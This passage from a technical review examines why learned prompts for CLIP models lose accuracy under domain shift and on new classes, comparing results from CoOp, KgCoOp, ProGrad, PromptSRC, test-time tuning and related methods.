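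Sketches usually have plain backgrounds, so the background cue is missing. With a background value of 0, the learned prompt's margin is 0.5, the same as the hand-written prompt's, so it loses its advantage but does no worse. This resembles the result for 16-vector prompts on ImageNet-Sketch, whose average gain across four encoders was 0.0 points. But a missing background doesn't explain why some of those prompts did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

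In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar example on artificial data with two features. One feature carried the meaning and separated the two classes by 3 units. The other was a shortcut that separated them by 6 units in training but reversed for new classes. A model trained with adversarial prompt tuning, which uses examples altered to fool the model, relied mostly on the shortcut because the larger separation made it the easier way to lower the loss. None of the model's answers on new classes withstood an attack. Because Chen and colleagues built the reversal into the data, the experiment shows that this mechanism can occur but doesn't show that it explains CoOp's losses under domain shift.

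### Tests with a known cue

*Amend to Alignment* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states this explanation most directly, attributing the failures of prompt learning under shift to alignment between the text vectors and spurious image features. Its method, CoOPood, uses two small projection layers to split the image vector into a stable part and a spurious part. It pulls the text vectors towards the stable part and pushes them away from the spurious one.

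The explanation is hard to check on benchmarks such as ImageNet-Sketch because nobody has identified the cue. Other datasets have a cue that researchers know in advance. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, trained CoOp on three of them:

- **Waterbirds** asks whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. About 95% of land birds appear on land, and about 95% of water birds on water.
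- **CelebA** asks whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most of the blond people are women.
- **MetaShift** asks whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors.

Combining class and cue gives four groups per dataset, such as water birds on land. A prompt that relies on the cue should do badly on the groups where the cue misleads. Jiang and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the worst group as well as overall, averaged over three runs:

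| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot, worst group | CoOp, worst group | Zero-shot, overall | CoOp, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 43.2 | 58.4 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| | CelebA | 82.9 | 23.9 | 85.8 | 94.4 |
| | MetaShift | 90.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 40.0 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| | CelebA | 62.7 | 32.2 | 73.5 | 95.3 |
| | MetaShift | 84.6 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 94.1 |

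The CelebA result matches the explanation's prediction. With ViT-L/14, CoOp is 8.6 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP overall but 59 points less accurate on its worst group. If both models kept their overall accuracy on the other images, CoOp would fall behind once its worst group made up about 13% of the test images, or possibly a smaller share.

On Waterbirds, CoOp raises worst-group accuracy by 15.2 points with one encoder and 9.1 with the other. The hand-written prompt is about 40% accurate in the worst group, so it already depends heavily on something that fails there. The duck-and-chicken example is based on the assumption that zero-shot CLIP uses shape alone, which seems to be wrong for real birds. Training can therefore reduce a harmful dependence as well as create one. Citing earlier work, Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy on water birds on land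 and land birds on water declines significantly after prompt tuning, but their own results for CoOp show no decline in the worst group.

Even the CelebA result has another possible explanation. Blond people are a minority in that dataset, so a learned prompt can raise overall accuracy by making CLIP predict "not blond" more often. This would lower accuracy on blond women as well as blond men. Accuracy on each of the four groups would show how much of the drop comes from gender and how much from the rarity of blond hair.

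Jiang and colleagues also show heat maps of the image regions that most influence the output. With ResNet-50, the maps suggest that zero-shot CLIP focuses on the birds and CoOp does not. Yet CoOp has higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, so the maps are a poor guide to which prompt leads to more errors caused by the background.

Because the image encoder stays frozen, a prompt can use a cue only if CLIP's image vector contains it. This condition seems easy to meet, since zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14 can identify the cue itself, such as land or water in the background, with a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% on Waterbirds, 97.1% on CelebA and 85.3% on MetaShift.

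These tests change how often familiar combinations occur, not how the images look. They show that a learned prompt can pick up a harmful cue, but not that this happens when a prompt trained on photographs is applied to paintings. The LoCoOp experiments trained prompts to ignore image backgrounds, but they measured detection of unknown classes without a domain shift.

### Overfitting during training

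Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause by tracking CoOp's accuracy during training. On several datasets, accuracy on test images of the training classes first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the training images kept improving. A user with too few labelled images to set some aside for validation would not notice the fall.

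Their hypothesis was that CoOp learns generally useful features early and spurious ones later. They tested it as follows:

1. Train CoOp for 50 passes over the images and save the prompt after each pass.
2. Find the main direction in which the prompt moved during passes 1 to 10, and do the same for passes 31 to 50. In each period, one direction accounted for about 90% of the variation.
3. Compare the two directions. Their inner product was between −0.06 and −0.01 on four datasets, where 0 means that they are at right angles.
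4. Start again from the same initial prompt, but allow it to move only in the main early directions. Repeat with the main late directions.

With $U$ as the matrix whose rows are the permitted directions, the restricted training step is

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, U^\top U\, \nabla_v L(v)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Multiplying by $U^\top U$ removes every part of the gradient that points in another direction.

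On Caltech101 with one image per class, training in the early directions reached a high accuracy and stayed there, while training in the late directions produced the usual rise and fall in accuracy. This is good evidence that movement in the late directions causes the overfitting on that dataset.

The right angle between the directions is weak evidence that one is useful and the other spurious. The prompts had 16 vectors of 512 numbers, or 8,192 numbers in all, and two random directions in a space that large have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, in size. The values for Caltech101 and pets, −0.0099 and −0.0124, are what two unrelated directions would give, so they show only that the prompt moved differently in the two periods. "Spurious" here is a name for the direction in which test accuracy falls, and Ma and colleagues don't identify any cue in the images that corresponds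 to it.

They also tested the restriction on the ImageNet variants, using ResNet-50 and four images per class:

| Test set | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoOp, early directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.18 | 59.74 | 62.48 |
| V2 | 51.34 | 52.52 | 55.36 |
| Sketch | 33.32 | 31.42 | 34.73 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.65 | 22.25 | 23.95 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.00 | 53.51 | 57.58 |

Ordinary CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP on Sketch and ImageNet-R, but it does better than zero-shot CLIP on all five sets when the prompt can move only in the directions from early in training.

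But most of the accuracy that the restriction recovers has little to do with domain shift. The restriction raises accuracy by 2.74 points on ImageNet itself and by an average of 2.98 points on the four variants, so late training makes the prompt worse almost everywhere. CoOp falls below zero-shot CLIP on Sketch and ImageNet-R because its lead there was too small to offset the drop. Only ImageNet-R shows a clearly larger gain from the restriction, at 4.07 points.

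Part of the benefit may also come from limiting the prompt to fewer directions, regardless of which part of training they come from. When Ma and colleagues took the directions from the whole of training, accuracy on food images with four shots still rose from 73.54% to 75.71%. Taking them from only the early part raised it to 77.69%, so roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on excluding late movement.

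More training images reduce ordinary overfitting, so comparing these four-shot results with the 16-shot results of Zhou and colleagues is another way to test for it. Both studies used ResNet-50 and 16 context vectors, and their zero-shot accuracies match.

| Test set | CoOp minus zero-shot, 4 shots | CoOp minus zero-shot, 16 shots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.56 | +4.77 | +3.21 |
| V2 | +1.18 | +3.77 | +2.59 |
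| Sketch | −1.90 | −0.58 | +1.32 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.49 | −1.04 | +1.45 |

With four times as many images, CoOp improves on all four sets, but less than half as much on Sketch and ImageNet-R as on ImageNet. A small training sample therefore explains part of the loss. The rest persists, and the gap between CoOp's gain on ImageNet and its result on Sketch widens from 3.5 to 5.4 points. This is consistent with the prompt also learning patterns that hold for ImageNet photographs but not for sketches. Longer prompts do better on ImageNet but worse on its variants, which is also consistent with this explanation.

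Overfitting on the training classes doesn't explain the loss on new classes either, because a prompt can keep improving on the classes it was trained on while becoming much worse on others. Ma and colleagues saw no rise and fall in accuracy on flowers or satellite images. But in their base-to-new test, CoOp's accuracy on new classes was 10.4 points below zero-shot CLIP's on flowers and 30.5 points below on satellite images, the largest loss on any of the 11 datasets.

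### Overconfidence and the order of scores

A classifier is overconfident if its predicted probabilities are higher than its accuracy. Cross-entropy encourages this, since doubling a margin of 1.3 lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.07 without changing the predicted class. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone does not explain poor detection of unknown classes on these metrics.

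In a problem with two known classes, doubling every margin raises every confidence and leaves the order unchanged. In this invented case, the margin is the higher score minus the lower one:

| Image | Margin | Confidence | Confidence after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Unknown A | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Known B | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Unknown B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

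The known image has the higher confidence in three of the four known-unknown pairs, both before and after doubling, so AUROC stays at 75%. FPR95 doesn't change either, because its threshold moves with the scores. Overconfidence does hurt a user who keeps a fixed threshold of 0.65, since both unknown images now pass instead of one. But in a two-class problem, AUROC can fall only if the order of the images changes.

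With more than two classes, doubling all the margins has the same effect as halving the temperature, which can change how images rank by their largest softmax probability, as in the husky and fox example. Uniform overconfidence can therefore lower AUROC at CLIP's default temperature. It has almost no effect on the ranking of MCM scores at a temperature of 1, because the score then rises almost in proportion to the gap between the highest cosine and the average one.

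Comparing results at the default temperature and with the MCM score is one way to distinguish overconfidence from worse ranking of known and unknown images. Ming and Li found that CoOp often detected unknown classes worse than zero-shot CLIP at the default temperature but better with the MCM score. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation in those cases, because the learned prompt still separated known from unknown images and the default temperature hid that separation. On iWildCam, a wildlife camera dataset, CoOp's AUROC was 5.07 points below zero-shot CLIP's even with the MCM score. Overconfidence alone can't explain that loss, because a lower AUROC means that some unknown images moved above known ones in the ranking.

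A spurious cue can cause such a change. In the duck-and-chicken example, suppose an unknown object floats on water and its shape resembles neither bird. Its shape contributes 0, but the learned prompt still adds 0.8 in favour of "duck":

| Image | Zero-shot confidence | Learned confidence | Learned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bird, usual background | 0.62 | 0.79 | Correct |
| Known bird, plain background | 0.62 | 0.62 | Correct |
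| Known bird, opposite background | 0.62 | 0.57 | Wrong |
| Unknown object on water | 0.50 | 0.69 | None is correct |

With the hand-written prompt, CLIP assigns higher confidence to every known bird than to the unknown object. With the learned prompt, it does so only for birds on their usual background. It still labels a bird on a plain background correctly, but with less confidence than it assigns to the unknown object, so detection of unknown objects can get worse without any loss of accuracy, as it did on iWildCam. A bird on the opposite background also gets the wrong label.

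The same mechanism could also explain the results on ImageNet, where CoOp detected unknown classes better than zero-shot CLIP when the known images were ordinary photographs, but worse when some of them were in a different style. However, nobody has shown which cue, if any, raised the scores of unknown images in those tests. Testing for overconfidence alone would be easier, since it only requires comparing the model's probabilities with its accuracy in each domain.

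### Test domains in CLIP's training data

The hand-written prompt might do better than learned prompts under domain shift because CLIP has already seen images from the supposedly new domains. Its training pairs came from the internet, which is full of sketches, cartoons and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) retrained CLIP on natural images only, and its performance on other kinds of images fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone, according to the summary in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). CLIP's robustness to sketches may therefore come mostly from having trained on similar pictures.

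The sketches in CLIP's training data explain why zero-shot CLIP is accurate on sketches, but not why a learned prompt would be less accurate. CoOp uses the same frozen encoders, so it benefits from the same training pictures. Explaining the drop also requires assuming that fitting the prompt to photographs moved the text vectors away from the image encoder's vectors for sketches. If the encoder had never processed sketches, zero-shot accuracy on them would be lower, so a learned prompt could reduce it less.

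Son and colleagues tested what happens when training changes CLIP's weights instead of its prompt. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 33 datasets, ranking them by how far they were from ImageNet. The distance score, from 0 to 100, averages one score for the images and one for the class names. They also included CoOp. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Distance from ImageNet | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | CoOp |
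|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 90.3 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
| Cars | 87.5 | 52.2 | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| Food | 85.6 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 43.9 | 59.7 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.8 | 32.3 | 35.3 | 32.8 |
| Average of all 33 | – | 51.1 | 47.0 | 52.4 |

On the three most distant datasets, full fine-tuning loses about 30 points and CoOp gains 3 to 5. Every method in the study that fine-tunes the whole model falls below zero-shot CLIP on the most extreme datasets, where CoOp and another method that trains few parameters do best. The study is therefore strong evidence that changing CLIP's weights can damage it, but it is not evidence against prompt learning.

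"Extreme" also mostly means new classes here. The image score alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with the fine-tuned model's performance, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score and −0.76 for the average of the two. ImageNet-Sketch counts as fairly close to ImageNet because its class names are identical, even though its images are very different.

CoOp's results in this study call for some caution. It is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on 13 of the 33 datasets, and two locations in the TerraIncognita wildlife photographs account for two thirds of its average gain. Zero-shot accuracy at those locations was below 5%, worse than guessing among the ten classes. The zero-shot baseline also seems weak in general. Zero-shot CLIP gets 54.2% on ImageNet here and CoOp gets 59.9%, but Zhou and colleagues reached 62.05% with the same type of encoder and a single hand-written prompt.

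Son and colleagues then tried to make the test domains unfamiliar to CLIP. They trained its image encoder until a small classifier could no longer distinguish the encoder's outputs for DomainNet pictures from its outputs for random noise. At the same time, they trained the model on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs to preserve its other abilities. They left DomainNet out of the 33 test datasets, but several of those datasets contain images in similar styles.

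On the PACS sketches, zero-shot accuracy fell from 83.3% to 30.0%, and CoOp's fell from 84.0% to 32.2%. Both prompts depended on what the encoder had learned about drawings and could not make up for the loss of that knowledge.

After this treatment, CoOp's average lead over zero-shot CLIP shrank from 1.3 points to zero, and the number of datasets on which it was less accurate rose from 13 to 18 of the 33. Its lead should have grown if familiar test domains helped only the hand-written prompt. Without the two unusual wildlife locations, the lead barely changed, going from 0.5 points to 0.2.

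This evidence is limited because making drawings look like noise is not the same as never having trained on them, and the treatment also damaged other abilities. The study also reports two different sets of zero-shot accuracies for the treated model, so CoOp's 29.1% on ImageNet-Sketch is above one baseline (27.4%) and below the other (30.7%). Fitting CoOp to photographs with a CLIP model trained only on natural images would avoid the damage. If the hand-written prompt still beat CoOp on sketches with that model, CLIP's familiarity with sketches could not be the reason.

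## What attempted remedies show about the cause

Many methods try to stop learned prompts from doing worse than hand-written ones. Each removes a suspected cause, so if performance recovers, that is some evidence for the explanation. But a remedy can work even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt will restore zero-shot accuracy whatever caused the loss, because it stops the prompt from changing.

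If a remedy removes a cause specific to domain shift, it should raise accuracy more in the target domain than in the source domain. If it raises accuracy equally in both, it has probably just improved the prompt overall.

### Staying close to the hand-written prompt

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, began with a correlation. Across 11 datasets, CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes, relative to zero-shot CLIP, when its text vectors had moved further from the hand-written ones. The texture dataset had both the largest distance and the largest relative loss, 20.6%. Their method, KgCoOp, adds a penalty on this distance to CoOp's loss:

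$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{hand}}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $w_i$ is the text vector from the learned prompt for class $i$, $w_i^{\text{hand}}$ is the corresponding vector from the hand-written prompt "a photo of a", and $K$ is the number of training classes. Yao and colleagues set $\lambda = 8$. The penalty is computed only on the training classes, but it also affects new classes because all classes share the same context vectors.

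With ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, KgCoOp's average accuracy on new classes was 73.6%, compared with 67.99% for CoOp. That recovers 5.6 of the 6.2 points by which CoOp trailed zero-shot CLIP. Accuracy on base classes fell by 1.9 points. The gains on the ImageNet variants were smaller:

| Prompt | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.51 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 | 59.28 |
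| KgCoOp | 71.20 | 64.10 | 48.97 | 50.69 | 76.70 | 60.11 |
| Difference | −0.31 | −0.10 | +0.98 | +0.98 | +1.49 | +0.83 |

KgCoOp is more accurate than CoOp on the three harder sets and slightly less accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This would be expected if CoOp learned something useful only for photographs like ImageNet's as it moved away from the hand-written prompt. A return to zero-shot behaviour can't explain the gains, because zero-shot CLIP is less accurate than CoOp on all four variants. The best prompt seems to lie between the hand-written one and CoOp's. However, the CoOp row repeats the 2022 results, so the CoOp and KgCoOp prompts probably come from different experiments.

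When Yao and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 8, the average squared distance fell from 0.18 to 0.006 and the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy rose from 75.38 to 77.0. At $\lambda = 10$, the harmonic mean fell to 76.79. With $\lambda = 0$ the method should be plain CoOp, but CoOp's harmonic mean in the paper's main comparison is only 74.60. About a third of KgCoOp's 2.4-point improvement may therefore come from something other than the penalty.

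Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, restrict the direction of each training step instead of the total distance. Their method, ProGrad, computes two gradients. The first, $G_d$, is the gradient of CoOp's classification loss. The second, $G_g$, is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the zero-shot class probabilities and the learned prompt's, which measures how far the two disagree. The training step then uses

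$$G = \begin{cases} G_d & \text{if } G_d\cdot G_g \ge 0\\[4pt] G_d - \dfrac{G_d\cdot G_g}{\lVert G_g\rVert^2}\,G_g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $G_g = (0, 1)$ and $G_d = (3, -2)$. Their dot product is −2, so following $G_d$ would increase the disagreement with zero-shot CLIP. ProGrad removes the conflicting part and uses $(3, 0)$ instead.

Zhu and colleagues trained prompts with four context vectors and four images per class on ImageNet, using four encoders. CoOp was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP in five of 16 comparisons on the variants, all on Sketch or ImageNet-R. ProGrad was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP in all 16. Its average gains over CoOp were:

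| ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 |

About half of the gain on Sketch and ImageNet-R also appears on ImageNet, so ordinary overfitting can explain that half. The rest appears only when the medium changes, which again suggests that CoOp learns something specific to photographs.

With ResNet-50, ProGrad raised accuracy on new classes from 61.26% to 65.96%, almost exactly the zero-shot level of 65.91%. It also raised accuracy on base classes by 1.3 points, so the recovery didn't come from learning less about them.

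It is less clear whether conflicting gradients cause the problem. In ordinary CoOp training, the angle between the two gradients settled at about 90 degrees, as it would for two unrelated directions. So CoOp's training doesn't seem to push steadily against the zero-shot predictions. The learned prompt may drift away from them because nothing in the loss keeps it close to them.

Zhu and colleagues compared ProGrad with a simpler remedy, knowledge distillation, which adds the divergence to the loss as a penalty. On 11 datasets without a domain shift, ProGrad averaged 62.61% with one shot, distillation at its best setting 61.52% and CoOp 59.46%. With 16 shots, ProGrad averaged 74.28%, distillation 73.39% and CoOp 73.49%, so distillation no longer helped. Removing only the conflicting part of each step thus worked better than penalizing all divergence from the zero-shot predictions, at least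 on familiar classes and kinds of images.

The method with the most informative ablation is PromptSRC, from Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*. It learns vectors in both of CLIP's encoders, at several layers, and adds three constraints:

1. Penalise differences between the prompted model and the original CLIP in their image vectors, text vectors and class probabilities.
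2. Average the prompts from all stages of training, giving most weight to the middle stages.
3. Use the average of 60 hand-written templates, instead of one, as the original text vector.

Khattak and colleagues added these one at a time and measured average accuracy on the 11 base-to-new datasets:

| Version | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 84.21 | 71.79 |
| Plus agreement with the original CLIP | 84.21 | 75.38 |
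| Plus averaging over training | 84.16 | 75.69 |
| Plus 60 templates | 84.26 | 76.10 |

The first constraint accounts for 3.59 of the 4.31 points gained on new classes and does not reduce performance on base classes. (The paper's text gives 3.95, apparently with two digits swapped.) The final result is 1.9 points above zero-shot CLIP, so here too the constraint does more than undo the effect of training.

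This ablation doesn't cover domain shift. PromptSRC averages 60.65% on the ImageNet variants, 1.37 points above CoOp, but the two methods differ in where they place the vectors as well as in their constraints. MaPLe, which also has vectors in both encoders but lacks these constraints, averages 60.27%, so the constraints may contribute as little as 0.4 points under domain shift.

### Weighting the two prompts for each image

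If a learned prompt is better on some images and the hand-written prompt on others, a system could keep both. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Distribution Detectors Lead to Stronger Generalizability of Vision-Language Prompt Tuning*, do this without any retraining:

1. Classify the image with each prompt.
2. Measure each prompt's confidence $c$ as the negative entropy of its class probabilities, scaled to run from −1 to 0.
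3. Compute the learned prompt's weight, $s = 1/(1+e^{-64(c_{\text{learned}}-c_{\text{hand}})})$.
4. Average the two sets of text vectors with weights $s$ and $1-s$, and classify the image again.

If the learned prompt's confidence is −0.20 and the hand-written prompt's is −0.25, the learned prompt gets a weight of 0.96, and swapping the two values reduces that weight to 0.04. The learned prompt should be more confident than the hand-written one on classes it was trained on, so comparing their confidences is a rough way to detect new classes. DeCoOp uses trained detectors for a similar purpose.

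These are the accuracies with ViT-B/16, before and after combining each learned prompt with the hand-written one:

| Learned prompt | New classes, alone | New classes, combined | ImageNet variants, alone | ImageNet variants, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 67.63 | 72.15 | 58.60 | 59.36 |
| CoCoOp | 72.36 | 74.37 | 59.96 | 59.81 |
| ProGrad | 70.10 | 73.95 | 59.61 | 59.48 |
| KgCoOp | 72.87 | 74.26 | 59.88 | 59.15 |

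All four prompts improve on new classes, but only CoOp improves on the variants. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is 6.5 points above CoOp's on new classes, at 74.13%, but 1.4 points below it on the variants, at an average of 57.18%. Handing even a random selection of images to the hand-written prompt would therefore help on new classes but hurt on the variants. Ding and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way. The variants have the same classes as the training images, so what the prompt learned about them is still useful, and the hand-written prompt has less to add.

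Their formula for the combined accuracy makes this explicit. If the system assigns a share $r$ of the images to the learned prompt and the rest to the hand-written one, then

$$P = q_{\text{learned}}\,r + q_{\text{hand}}\,(1-r)$$

where each $q$ is a prompt's accuracy. According to this formula, the combination can never beat the better of the two prompts. Yet on ImageNet-Sketch it reached 48.09%, while CoOp alone got 46.96% and zero-shot CLIP 46.09%. The formula leaves out the possibility that the more confident prompt is more often right about that particular image. Averaging the text vectors may also cancel some errors. Both effects could help without any detection of new classes or domains.

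Results from a fixed average support this reading. Giving both prompts equal weight for every image raised the harmonic mean of base-class and new-class accuracy from CoOp's 74.24 to 75.81. Using a detector to set the weights for each image raised it to 76.85, so equal weighting achieved about 60% of the improvement without a detector.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the hand-written prompt with a second learned one, combining ProGrad with KgCoOp. The pair averaged 60.36% on the ImageNet variants, higher than either prompt alone and the best result in their comparison. Adding the hand-written prompt back lowered the scores of the same two methods. If losing zero-shot knowledge were the main problem under domain shift, one would expect the hand-written prompt to raise those scores, although both methods already keep their prompts close to it.

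### An ensemble with and without domain shift

*COOkeD* averages the class probabilities of three models: an ordinary classifier trained on the task, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image vectors (a linear probe), and zero-shot CLIP. None of them uses a learned prompt, but the linear probe, like CoOp, is trained on source images while CLIP's weights stay frozen.

The study measures accuracy and detection with and without shifted images of the known classes, keeping the models and the unknown images the same. The results are for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with ViT-B/16 as the CLIP encoder and a ResNet-18 as the ordinary classifier. The AUROC values are based on the largest softmax probability.

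| Known images | Measure | Ordinary classifier | Linear probe | Zero-shot | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 69.23 | 74.61 | 67.01 | 77.26 |
| | AUROC, NINCO | 77.66 | 76.92 | 75.06 | 82.22 |
| | AUROC, iNaturalist | 87.06 | 89.07 | 88.54 | 93.01 |
| Ordinary and shifted | Accuracy | 48.77 | 61.94 | 59.22 | 64.67 |
| | AUROC, NINCO | 63.91 | 60.40 | 66.17 | 68.12 |
| | AUROC, iNaturalist | 76.25 | 74.91 | 81.90 | 83.79 |

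Without shifted images, the linear probe beats zero-shot CLIP on all three measures. With them, it is still more accurate, but its AUROC is 5.8 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's on NINCO and 7.0 points lower on iNaturalist. Only the known images changed, so they must have caused the reversal. CoOp showed the same pattern on ImageNet with 1,000 known classes, but that comparison used prompts trained separately in two studies. The linear probe's result suggests that fitting any small component to source images, not just learned words, may be enough to cause the problem.

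Removing the linear probe from the ensemble lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 77.26% to 75.64% and average AUROC from 84.08% to 83.50%. On shifted images, removing it lowers accuracy from 64.67% to 62.67% but raises AUROC from 68.70% to 70.14%. The probe therefore harms detection only under domain shift, where it still improves accuracy. This harm disappears with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, where AUROC under shift is 75.18% with the probe and 74.79% without it.

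### Learning from the test image alone

If training on the source domain causes the loss, a method that skips such training should avoid it. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), the method that Shu and colleagues proposed, starts from "a photo of a" and adjusts the prompt separately for each test image:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image and add the original, for 64 views in all.
2. Classify every view and keep the most confident tenth.
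3. Average the class probabilities of the views that remain, and compute the entropy of the average.
4. Take one training step that lowers this entropy, and classify the image with the adjusted prompt.

The entropy of the averaged prediction is low only when the views are both confident and in agreement. If one view gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each view is confident, but their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes. No step uses the image's label.

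TPT averages 60.81% on the four ImageNet variants with ViT-B/16, compared with 59.28% for CoOp and 59.42% for the ensemble of 80 templates. Its lead over CoOp may not mean that training on ImageNet is the problem, because Shu and colleagues also ran TPT starting from CoOp's prompt instead of the hand-written one, and most results improved. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose on all four variants and the average reached 62.83%. With ResNet-50, it rose on three of the four. If training on ImageNet had damaged CoOp's prompt for other domains, that prompt should have been the worse starting point.

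Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, questioned whether TPT's benefit comes from the prompt at all. Their method, MTA (MeanShift for Test-time Augmentation), uses the same kind of random crops but leaves the text unchanged. It replaces the image vector with a weighted average $m$ of the views' vectors $f_p$:

$$m = \frac{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)\,f_p}{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)}$$

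The function $K$ gives more influence to views near $m$. The weight $y_p$ estimates how reliable view $p$ is, and it is high when the view lies near $m$ or when its class probabilities resemble those of other highly weighted views. Because $m$ appears on both sides of the equation, the method starts with $m$ equal to the original image's vector, then updates $m$ and the weights in turn until they stop changing.

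MTA averages 63.16% over ImageNet and its variants, against 62.40% for TPT, and runs nearly three times as fast. These are the gains over zero-shot CLIP with a single prompt, in percentage points:

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | +4.78 | +3.34 | +1.93 | +1.84 | +1.23 |
| TPT | +2.21 | +2.55 | +1.91 | +6.76 | +3.06 |
| MTA | +2.56 | +2.75 | +2.52 | +9.54 | +2.94 |

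TPT and MTA gain about as much on the variants as on ImageNet, except on ImageNet-A, where they gain more. Using several crops of an image seems to help classification whether or not the domain has changed. The large gain on ImageNet-A fits this, since a crop can remove distracting surroundings from a difficult photograph. On Sketch, the cleanest test of domain shift, TPT is no better than CoOp.

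MTA improves on zero-shot CLIP only if it gives some views more weight than others. Over 15 datasets, a version that weighted all views equally averaged 59.93%, below zero-shot CLIP's 62.09%. Keeping only the most confident tenth of views, as TPT does, gave 63.27%, and the full method gave 64.14%. MTA's advantage over TPT depends on the task. On the ten specialised datasets, MTA averaged 64.63%, TPT 64.76%, and the ensemble of 80 templates 65.16%.

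### Dropout and image statistics

Two newer methods change the training in other ways. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Dropout Prompt Learning*, randomly remove some of the text and image tokens during training, so that the prompt can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Removing a crucial token would break the match between image and text, so the method removes less important tokens more often:

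$$p_j = p_{\max} - I_j\,(p_{\max}-p_{\min})$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of removing token $j$, and $I_j$ is its importance from 0 to 1, which the method estimates from how much attention the token receives. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the most important token would have a 10% chance of removal and the least important a 50% chance.

Chen and colleagues argue that strict penalties on the distance from CLIP's original vectors, like the one in KgCoOp, are too restrictive when combined with dropout. They allow the vectors to differ as long as the difference carries little information about the class. They report gains of 5.10 points over KgCoOp and 2.13 over PromptSRC in the base-to-new test. Adding each gain to the harmonic mean in the corresponding paper gives 82.1, so the gains appear to be differences in harmonic mean. If so, a looser constraint can do better than a strict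 one, and staying as close as possible to the hand-written prompt is not what matters most. The gains don't measure performance under domain shift, because base and new classes come from the same datasets.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gram-Anchored Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models via Second-Order Statistics*, aim at domain shift directly. They suspect that methods such as CoCoOp, which adapt the prompt to each image, rely too much on features that change with visual style. Their method, GAPL, adds a summary of the whole image:

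$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_{nj}^2$$

$F_{nj}$ is the value of feature $j$ in image region $n$, so $g_j$ measures how strongly the feature appears anywhere in the image. A small network turns these values into multipliers for the text vectors. The method also compares the text with individual image regions. At test time, it mixes in text vectors from hand-written templates with a weight of 30%.

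GAPL averages 61.12% on the ImageNet variants, against 60.65% for PromptSRC and 59.28% for CoOp. If the image summary made the prompt less sensitive to style, its advantage over PromptSRC should be largest on sketches and renditions. Instead, the differences are:

| ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.63 | +2.08 | +0.58 | −0.47 | −0.30 |

GAPL's higher average comes from ImageNetV2, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's. Without that set, GAPL is slightly behind PromptSRC. GAPL classifies well, but these results give little support to the explanation based on style. In the base-to-new test, it reaches 78.12% on new classes, two points above PromptSRC, although the image summary was not meant to handle a change of classes.

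### How much of the loss the remedies explain

There is good evidence that learned prompts lose accuracy on new classes by moving too far from CLIP's original text vectors or predictions. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC limit this movement in different ways, and accuracy recovers each time. PromptSRC's ablation adds the first constraint without changing anything else.

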